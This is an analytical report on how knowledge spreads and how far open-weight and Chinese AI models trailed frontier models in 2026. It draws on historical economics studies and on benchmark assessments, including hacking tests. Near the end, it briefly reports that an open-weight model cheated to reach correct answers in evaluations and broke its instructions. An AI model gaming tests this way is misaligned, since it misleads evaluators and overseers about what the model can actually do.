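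Airlines might have sent their first jets to cities that were already booming, which would make jets look more useful than they were. Regulation limited this risk, because a federal agency decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Pauly and Stipanicic also calculated what travel times would have been if airlines had kept their 1951 routes, passengers had never waited for a connection and every route had used the average aircraft of the year. Decisions about particular routes can't affect these calculated times. Using them instead of the real timetables gives similar results, with somewhat larger effects.

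They then estimated how travel time affected citations between patents from different companies:

| Distance between inventors | Change in citations when travel time falls by 10% |
|---|---|
| Under 300 km | No detectable change |
| 300–1,000 km | About +0.9% |
| 1,000–2,000 km | About +0.9% |
| Over 2,000 km | About +1.7% |

At the longest distances, a 41% cut in travel time therefore raised citations by about 7%. Citations over those distances rose by 21% in total, so jets account for about a third of the increase. A more recent abstract of *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge* puts the share at 30%.

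The paper attributes the effect to face-to-face contact, although it has no records of who met whom. Two findings support this explanation. Faster flights made no difference where people could easily drive, and the results hardly change when the analysis allows for better highways, lower fares or telephone ownership. The telephone measure is crude, since it is the share of households with a line in 1960. But Americans could already call each other and send letters cheaply, and faster travel still increased the use of ideas from distant places.

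Pauly and Stipanicic are the only ones of the four to test directly for catch-up. They first measure each city's access to knowledge created elsewhere:

access = Σ (patents in another city) × (travel time to that city)<sup>β</sup>

Here Σ sums over all the other cities, and β, which is negative, measures how citations fall as travel time rises. With the long-distance estimate of −0.17, halving the travel time to a city makes its patents count for about 12% more. They then estimate how much a rise in access increases a city's own patenting.

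Better access by jet raised patenting by an estimated 4.5% a year in the initially least innovative quarter of cities and 3.4% a year in the most innovative quarter. Patenting actually grew by 7.2% and 1.9% a year, so jets explain about a fifth of the convergence (1.1 of 5.3 percentage points). Most of the less innovative cities were not near the old centers in the Northeast and Midwest, so their travel times fell more. They also gained more patents from the same increase in access.

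These patenting figures are less convincing than the citation figures. The 3.5% annual growth attributed to jets for the country as a whole adds up to about 68% over 15 years. Access can't have risen by much more than an eighth, since few travel times fell by more than half. For the estimate to be right, patenting must have responded extremely strongly to a modest increase in access. However, the analysis compares research sites within the same city, so local population growth or government spending can't easily explain the result.

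The absolute gap in patents can also widen while weaker cities grow faster in percentage terms. If a leading city has 1,000 patents and a weaker one has 100, growth of 3.4% adds 34 patents to the first, while growth of 4.5% adds 4.5 to the second. New York alone produced a quarter of the sample's patents in 1951.

Faster transport doesn't always help weaker places. Pauly and Stipanicic contrast their findings with studies of 19th-century steamships, which contributed to economic divergence between countries, and of new highways in China, which slowed growth in outlying counties. Steamships and highways moved goods, exposing weaker places to competition from stronger ones. Jets had little effect on trade in goods but carried people who shared what they knew.

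### What is left to speed up in AI

Each historical change has a rough equivalent in AI, but some of them have already gone about as far as they can.

| Historical change | Closest equivalent in AI | Room for further gains in speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | Announcements and test scores for new models | Almost none; news arrives in minutes |
| Penny post | Preprints and email | Almost none; sending them is free |
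| BITNET | Shared code, data and model repositories | Little in delivery; more in finding partners |
| Jets | Visits, conferences and job changes | Substantial, because people still have to travel |

The telegraph study implies that speed matters most when a follower can act on a message immediately. Steinwender estimates that a day's delay raised the variance of the price difference by about 23%. If the effect is proportional, removing the last hour of delay would reduce the variance by only about 1%. An AI company that learns of a rival's success an hour sooner can change its plans sooner, but it will still need months to train a model.

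The penny post shows that reducing the cost of communication can have a large effect when that cost is high. For AI papers, it is already close to zero. The remaining barriers correspond to the part of the distance penalty that cheap postage did not remove, and even free delivery would not remove them.

Understanding new research may now be a bigger obstacle than getting hold of it. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a theory by the economists Enrico Berkes and Ruben Gaetani in which ideas spread only as far as people can understand them. As a field builds on more earlier work, its scientists have stronger reasons to write for specialists, and fewer outsiders can follow. If this is right, papers could reach everyone on the day they appear and still be useful to a shrinking share of readers. Clearer explanations and better training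 would then help followers more than faster delivery.

Evidence from BITNET suggests that shared tools help followers who are already capable and have a stronger partner nearby. A well-equipped university or company close to a leading laboratory would therefore benefit more than a beginner with an internet connection. But BITNET's users wanted to work together. A leading AI company has little reason to give a competitor its data or split a project with it, so these gains are more likely among universities and open-weight developers than between the frontier and its closest rivals.

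Of these technologies, jets provide the best evidence of what instant publication fails to transmit. They increased the flow of knowledge between people who already had letters and telephones, which suggests that meeting in person conveyed something those channels did not. Easier travel or hiring might therefore help AI followers more than further improvements in online sharing, although jets had only a modest effect on citations even when travel times nearly halved.

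None of the three research studies measured how long one place took to match another's best work, so their findings can't be converted into months of catch-up lag. The studies also cover people who were free to share what they knew, mostly within a single country.

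## When governments opened or closed access to knowledge

Governments have also changed what people could read at times when mail and travel were no faster than before. The Japanese government paid for translations of Western technical books in the nineteenth century, and from 1975 the US patent office placed its patents in more and more libraries around the country. During and after the world wars, governments and scientists closed access to knowledge. These cases help explain who can use knowledge that suddenly becomes readable and how secrecy harms the side that imposes it.

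### Technical books in Japanese

In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. These figures come from library catalogs in 33 languages, compiled for *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). The paper uses Japan to test whether a country needed technical books in its own language to adopt the machinery of the Industrial Revolution.

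Japan opened to Western trade in 1858, and a reforming government took power in 1868. In 1883, manufactured goods still made up about a quarter of exports. Their share began to climb in 1884 and settled at around 60% after 1896.

One obstacle was that Japanese had no words for the railroad, the steam engine or the telegraph, and readers would have been confused if every translator had invented their own. A government institute published a small English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, reprinted it widely in 1866 and followed it with a much larger one in 1871. Translators built the new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers knew, so "telegraph" became *denshin*, or "electric message". About 100 new words a year had been entering the language, and that rate hardly changed after American visitors demonstrated a working locomotive and telegraph in 1854. It rose to about 500 in the 1860s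 and to more than 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary.

The government also employed at least 74% of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could trace from 1870 to 1885. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a competitor could paraphrase one and sell it. Translators produced only 8 Western technical books in Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

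The founding of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill suggests how much time Japan had lost to the language barrier. The technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, read Dutch but not English, so his employer sent an English book on spinning to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Ishikawa's appointment.

To test whether the books mattered, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry could learn from British inventions. They compared the wording of 460 English-language manuals, sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852:

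relevance = (P · M) / (|P| |M|)

P and M list how often each word or two-word phrase appears in the patents and in an industry's manuals, respectively, with less weight on words that appear everywhere. The score is 0 if the two share no vocabulary and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146 and lead 0.007. The study then compared the scores with export growth from 1880 to 1910 in 37 countries and colonies.

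In Japan, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. Elsewhere, high-scoring industries grew about 3 points a year more slowly on average. They grew about 7 points more slowly in places where people spoke none of the four main technical languages, and at almost the same rate as other industries in places where people spoke one of them.

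The timing also fits. Between 1875 and 1880, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than its others, as in other poor countries. The relationship between score and growth reversed around 1890 and was strongly positive by 1895, soon after the growth in technical books.

Comparing industries within Japan rules out explanations based on reforms that helped all of them equally, such as a better postal service. Schooling is harder to rule out because it expanded as the books multiplied, and educated workers may have mattered most in the industries that British patents described. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 58% in 1879 to 91% in 1890. Juhász and colleagues treat schooling as part of the explanation, because it built the capacity to use the books.

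Japan's government also paid for tacit knowledge. One purchasing agent wanted the country to import a foreign instructor, "a live machine", with each machine it bought. The government hired 2,400 foreigners, whose pay was about 2% of its spending in 1876. It could afford this because it taxed heavily. By 1884, it was raising eight times as much revenue per person as China.

The policy worked, but it did not bring Japan to the frontier at the time. By 1910, Japanese cotton-spinning and weaving mills produced 96% to 98% as much per unit of capital as British mills, compared with 79% and 66% for Chinese mills. But the newest patents in the main test were nearly 40 years old when Japan's exports shifted toward the industries that used them.

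China later tried something similar without the same result. It had about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame Mao's economic policies and conclude that books in the local language were necessary for industrialization but not sufficient. The Chinese case is good evidence that they were not sufficient, but it is less certain that they were necessary, since Japan is the only poor country in the sample that published on this scale.

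### Patent libraries in the United States

American inventors who wanted to read a patent in the 1970s knew the language and usually had the training to understand it, but the documents could be far away. The law grants a patent in return for publishing the invention. In a summary of their research, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) note that the Supreme Court has called this disclosure the "quid pro quo of the right to exclude". Some legal scholars doubt that anyone learns much from patents. If they are right, the public gets little in return for granting them.

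*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman et al., 2021) tested this using the libraries that the patent office added to its network between 1975 and 1997. Patent rights apply nationwide, but libraries in different places joined at different times. Adding a library therefore made patents easier for local inventors to read without changing what the law allowed them to do.

After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8% to 20% relative to similar regions. Inventors also used more ideas from outside their region, which weakened the localization described earlier. The effect was strongest in technologies where patents explain more, which suggests that inventors gained from reading the patents rather than from some other benefit of a library.

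An earlier version of the study found that the advantage disappeared after the internet arrived. We would expect this if the libraries helped by giving inventors access to patents, since inventors everywhere could now read them online. Most AI papers can already be read online from anywhere.

The two openings helped people who were not equally ready to invent. A library was enough for American inventors, while Japan needed dictionaries, schools, foreign teachers and a new tax to pay for them. Patent counts don't settle whether weaker American regions caught up with stronger ones.

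### The scientific boycott after 1914

When the First World War began, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in the Central Powers, mainly Germany and Austria-Hungary. German scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. After the war, Allied scientists kept their former enemies out of international associations and most conferences as punishment for supporting the war effort. The boycott formally ended in 1926.

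Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger measured how far access fell in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue on arrival, and the stamps show that a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach them before the war, 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918.

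References to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to references to research from home. Scientists could have been either unaware of the other side's recent work or unwilling to credit it. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the newer work.

Iaria and colleagues then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They defined frontier research as the papers that became the most cited 1% in their field, and compared fields that had relied on the enemy's frontier research with fields that had relied on their own country's. American biochemistry and biology are a good example:

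| Where each field's frontier references came from, before the war | US biochemists | US biologists |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy camp (mainly Germany) | 32% | 6% |
| Friendly foreign countries (mainly Britain) | 12% | 27% |
| United States | 56% | 67% |

After 1914, US biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as biologists'. The output of Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost any other scientists, fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that used only domestic frontier research. The affected scientists also produced less Nobel-nominated work, and fewer of the new terms they coined appeared in later patents. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

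Losing access to the most cited 1% of papers reduced scientists' output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. Output fell by 5 to 15 times as many papers for scientists of above-average productivity as for the rest, because more capable scientists gained more from frontier research.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but the results hold after accounting for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory. They also hold without the chemists, whom both sides recruited to develop poison gas. Iaria and colleagues can't say how much of the loss came from late journals and how much from missed conferences and letters. Because their method compares one group of scientists with another, it also can't detect a loss that both groups shared.

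### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940, the US Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defense. An order suspended the patent application and banned disclosure, and violators faced up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly 1 in 25 applications. They covered technologies including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The office canceled almost all of the orders on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

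Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how the orders affected the companies that received them and later inventors. He first compared how often companies patented in a given technology before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications there that the office had made secret. The table shows the estimated change in a company's chance of patenting in that technology at all in 1946–1950 if all of its wartime applications there, rather than none, had become secret.

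| Type of patent owner | Change in chance of patenting, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | −27 |
| Not working for the government's wartime research office | −40 |
| Working for that office | +12 (not significant) |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22 (not significant) |

The effects lasted until at least 1960. Some companies may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks this is less likely, because in that case large companies would have changed their behavior most.

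Gross's test of later invention relies on nearly all the orders ending on one day. An inventor who filed in 1940 could face five years of secrecy, while one who filed in 1945 faced only a few months. Because secret patents were more important than average to begin with, Gross compared the gap between secret and ordinary patents from 1945 with the same gap for 1940. Among owners outside the wartime research program, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation. The difference came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions by several years rather than prevented them.

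Secrecy also kept products off the market. New chemical terms from secret patents almost never appeared in the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 they were as common there as new terms from other patents.

The orders appear to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Until 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common in other patents, or in the books Google has scanned, than stems from ordinary patents. They became more common as soon as the orders ended. Other wartime security rules also restricted what people could publish, so the patent orders may not explain the whole effect. The test also doesn't show whether Germany or Japan would have used the inventions.

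The evidence on harm has gaps too. The patent office did not print citations until 1947, and Gross could identify only about three-quarters of the orders. Patenting in the most affected technologies grew quickly both before and after the war, so the damage to American invention as a whole may have been small.

### What secrecy costs the leader

The boycott and the secrecy orders suggest that secrecy also slows the side that imposes it, although companies and governments usually justify it by its effect on rivals. Secrecy makes it harder for researchers at home to build on each other's work, as the missing follow-on inventions show. Rivals may also stop sharing in return, which is roughly what happened to Allied biochemists.

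American officials saw the first problem in August 1945, when they worried that permanent secrecy orders would drive invention underground and slow technical progress. Industry groups raised similar objections in 2012, when the patent office asked whether it should also keep economically important inventions secret. The second problem appears in a debate about restricting people rather than documents. LSE Business Review's *Should Chinese citizens be kept away from sensitive research at US universities?* applies the boycott findings to that debate.

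Secrecy widens a lead only if it slows the follower more than the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sides would improve by 10 points a year without secrecy. If secrecy cuts the follower's progress by 20% and the leader's by 5%, the capability gap widens by 1.5 points a year (9.5 − 8). If it cuts the leader's progress by 25% instead, the gap shrinks by half a point a year, and both sides improve more slowly.

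But a leader that does far more of its own research may have less to lose from closed access. Scientists who relied on research from their own country lost less than those who relied on the enemy's. Neither large companies nor those that worked for the wartime research office showed a clear loss from secrecy orders. Gross points out that an established company may even benefit if secrecy hurts its competitors more.

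This objection is serious, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The boycott study used home-reliant scientists as its baseline, so their own losses are unknown. The patent study estimates a 22-point fall for large companies, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero but does not show that they were immune. Government contractors may have done better because they could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted partners and had a customer for it. If so, a leader's losses depend less on its size than on how many capable people can still share its secrets.

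AI developers face a milder version of the boycott for now. Leading American companies withhold many of their methods, while Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open-weight models. The leaders can therefore learn from followers while sharing little in return, an advantage they would lose if the followers withheld their work too.

### Evidence that would decide it for AI

Wartime science and patents can't tell us how large these effects are for AI, where a few companies do much of the leading work and compute limits what followers can do with an idea. The following evidence would help:

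- **Where the leaders' improvements come from.** A leading company could trace each recent gain in algorithmic efficiency to its own staff, a rival's publication or university research. If nearly all came from its own staff, the counterargument would be right for that company. If a third came from outside, a closed field would cost it a good deal.
- **What happens at home when a topic closes.** When companies stop publishing on one technique but continue on another, researchers could compare later progress on each, much as Gross compared long and short periods of secrecy. They would need to measure American universities and smaller American companies separately from foreign followers, because secrecy aims to slow only the second group.
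- **How long followers take to match secret and published methods.** Similar delays would mean that secrecy buys little, whatever it costs. The histories of GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 offer a first comparison.
- **Whether the best researchers stay.** The most productive scientists lost most from the boycott. If leading AI researchers produce less, or leave, when their employers stop them from publishing or from talking to other teams, then secrecy is costing the leader its scarcest input.

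The companies hold most of the data for the first and last of these. Outsiders can already attempt the other two using papers, code and model release dates, although methods that a company never announced are harder to date.

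## How far behind followers were in 2026

Published estimates of the catch-up lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to almost a year, and one analyst reached both figures in a single article. The estimates differ because testers choose different benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and different followers, and because some measure past lags while others forecast.

Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons mostly covered the same models, because the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) made the best open-weight models.

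The best open-weight models have not always been Chinese, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. In the summer of 2024, the best open-weight model was American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model until that September. In late 2025, CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The Chinese model did better on software repair (56% against 43%) and worse on one set of hacking challenges (40% against 50%).

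### Three ways to date a follower

From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. The average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

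The average lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Every score is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The two rules can give different lags for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so under the stricter rule it was at least five months behind. But the plausible ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and Gemini 3 Pro (151 to 161) overlap, so the two could easily count as equal under the looser rule, which would make the lag shorter.

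A rough calculation supports the stricter figure. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

**Placing models and tasks on one scale.** CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

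probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compares the follower with earlier American models on the same scale.

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release.

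One way to measure the lag is to compare when closed and open-weight models first pass the same benchmark score. This method needs no statistical model of ability. The researcher marks a series of scores on a benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing each mark and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

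Based on about 110 such crossings on 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The method needs scores from the right models on each test, and some of these were often missing, so the researcher has to judge which crossings to trust. Some of the 2023 and 2024 scores also came from the models' developers.

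The three methods also differ in when they measure the lag. Suppose an open-weight model arrives four months behind the frontier and the next one comes three months later. Measuring only on release days gives a lag of four months, while measuring every day, as Epoch AI does, gives an average of 5.5 months because the lag grows to seven months before the next release. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is still lower than CAISI's, which suggests that Epoch AI's generous matching rule has a large effect.

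### What 460 points mean

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave it a score of 800, give or take 28. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had 1260, also give or take 28. The scale resembles chess ratings, and a difference of 400 points means tenfold odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. The two models differ by 460 points:

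odds ratio = 10<sup>460/400</sup> = 10<sup>1.15</sup> ≈ 14

GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are therefore about 14 times as high. The effect on its success rate depends on how hard the task is.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |

If DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, the odds of the best American model solving a typical task rose fourteenfold between August 2025 and April 2026.

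A single ability score hides uneven skills because its formula assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall, but in cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

### A 3 percent gap and an eight-month lag

Newspaper reports often put the gap much lower. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3%. The group's earlier estimates were 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

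A 3% gap in scores and an eight-month lag can both be accurate, because a small gap can take a long time to close, especially on a test the leaders have nearly mastered. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include differences of both sizes.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
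| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

On a third set of mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%. Someone who tested only mathematics would therefore report a 3-point gap between two models that CAISI places eight months apart. Even in mathematics, that gap understates the difference, because the follower made about four times as many mistakes.

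Percentage gaps also depend on where a scale starts. Kimi K2.6 scored 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model in April, on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. Most of the difference between these gaps comes from the scales, since the index has no natural zero. If Epoch AI added 1,000 points to every score, the percentage gap would almost vanish, but the lag in time would stay the same.

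Percentage gaps from different series can't be compared with each other. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by China Daily, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for May was more than three times as large. A falling percentage within one series is better evidence that followers are improving, but it can also mean that the leaders already answer almost every question correctly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written.

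### What makes the lag look shorter or longer

**Tuning to public tests.** A model's score on a well-known benchmark rises faster than its general ability when its developer trains it on similar tasks or fails to remove the benchmark's questions from the training text. Training on a stronger model's outputs may also produce such narrow strengths.

There is fairly good evidence that tuning makes open-weight models look better than they are. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and the score-timing method gives nearly twice the lag on those benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. The lag was eight months on CAISI's set, which includes unpublished tasks and which CAISI fixed before seeing any results.

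Zhipu AI similarly placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

Private tests can instead overstate the lag, because some are only partly private. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and companies can see ARC-AGI-2 questions when testers send them to their closed models. If this access helped the closed models, they reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, and the true lag is shorter than the eight to ten months measured on private tests.

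Poor hosting can make Chinese open-weight models seem further behind than they are. A tester who wants to keep questions secret may avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use another company that runs the same weights. That company may have set the model up badly or compressed it to save money, which lowers the score. Closed models don't have this problem, because only the developer and its partners run them.

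CAISI avoided it by downloading the weights, running them on its own rented servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. But setup still affected scores, and GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt that Zhipu AI recommends.

Counting in-house models can widen the measured gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected users, but its staff had been able to use a version since February 24. Dating the frontier from internal use instead of the announcement would add about six weeks to the time a follower needed to match the model. Epoch AI's index had no score for Mythos Preview that spring, but CAISI tested it, and it scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2.

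Hosting problems and partly private tests make the lag look larger than it is, while tuning and unreleased models make it look smaller. For most purposes, tuning and unreleased models probably matter more. CAISI still found a lag of six to eight months when it controlled the hosting, and nobody outside the leading companies can fully correct for those companies' unreleased models.

### Looking back and looking ahead

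All the lags so far are backward-looking, because they measure the age of the frontier models that today's followers match. A planner may care more about the forward-looking lag, which is how long followers will take to match today's frontier. That lag has to be forecast, and it equals the backward-looking lag only if followers stay the same length of time behind the frontier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, shows how much these choices matter. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The set contained no cybersecurity or long-document tests and little advanced mathematics. An independent analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), calculates K3's lag in several ways.

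| Calculation | Lag |
|---|---|
| Backward, on an index that gives 58% of its weight to agent and short coding tasks | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Backward, on Epoch AI's index (preliminary score of 155.5) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Backward, from trend lines through successive American and Chinese leaders on Epoch AI's index | 6.1 months |
| Forward, until Chinese models match Mythos Preview | About 11 months |

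The first figure comes from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index is a reasonable measure of everyday usefulness, as scaling01 acknowledges, but a weaker measure of difficult reasoning. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

The forward figure is much less certain. It assumes that Chinese progress continues in a straight line, and it uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview, which scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The plausible range is about nine to 14 months. The forecast falls below nine months if Moonshot or Zhipu AI continues on its own trend instead of the slower trend for China as a whole.

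### Cybersecurity

Governments have measured the lag in hacking skill more carefully than most, because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It estimates that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

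The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it didn't tune the tests to get the most out of those models.

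Kimi K3 set a new open-weight record later that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The best models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 had come closer to the frontier, but it turned none of the flaws into such an attack.

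Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 soon went further and could build complete attacks on its own, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on August 21, so an open-weight model had gained this kind of ability within about four and a half months of Mythos Preview's announcement. The July forecast of the lag in general capability was at least twice as long.

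Having the same kind of ability is a lower standard than being equally good, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That gap is still shorter than the one forecast in July, although the finding covers only cyber.

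These scores could be too high if the tests counted answers that models reached by cheating. The testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models can cheat too, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

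The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | Who trails whom | Earlier | 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Open-weight behind closed | About 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January–May) | Held, or slightly longer |
| Timing of equal scores | Open-weight behind closed | Shortest around January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private | Longer since January 2025 |
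| AISI's hacking tests | Open-weight behind closed | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (July) | Shorter |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage | Chinese behind American | 10–15% (2025–26) | About 3% (October) | Smaller gap, not a lag |

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier rose from three months to four, but that increase is too small to prove that they are falling further behind. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and used a somewhat different method. The lag also varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B briefly had no lag.

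The rise in the score-timing data since January 2025 is better evidence of a longer lag, because it appears in both public and private tests, which share no benchmarks. But the lag was at its shortest in the series that month, when DeepSeek-R1 had just appeared, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. The later rise is therefore compatible with no overall change since 2023.

Chinese developers have clearly gained ground over the longer period. By the score-timing method, Chinese open-weight models have trailed the frontier by about as much as open-weight models in general since July 2024. Before then their lag was notably longer, presumably because American companies had built the strongest open-weight models. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterward. The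 gap did shrink, but CAISI measured a lag of well over three months.

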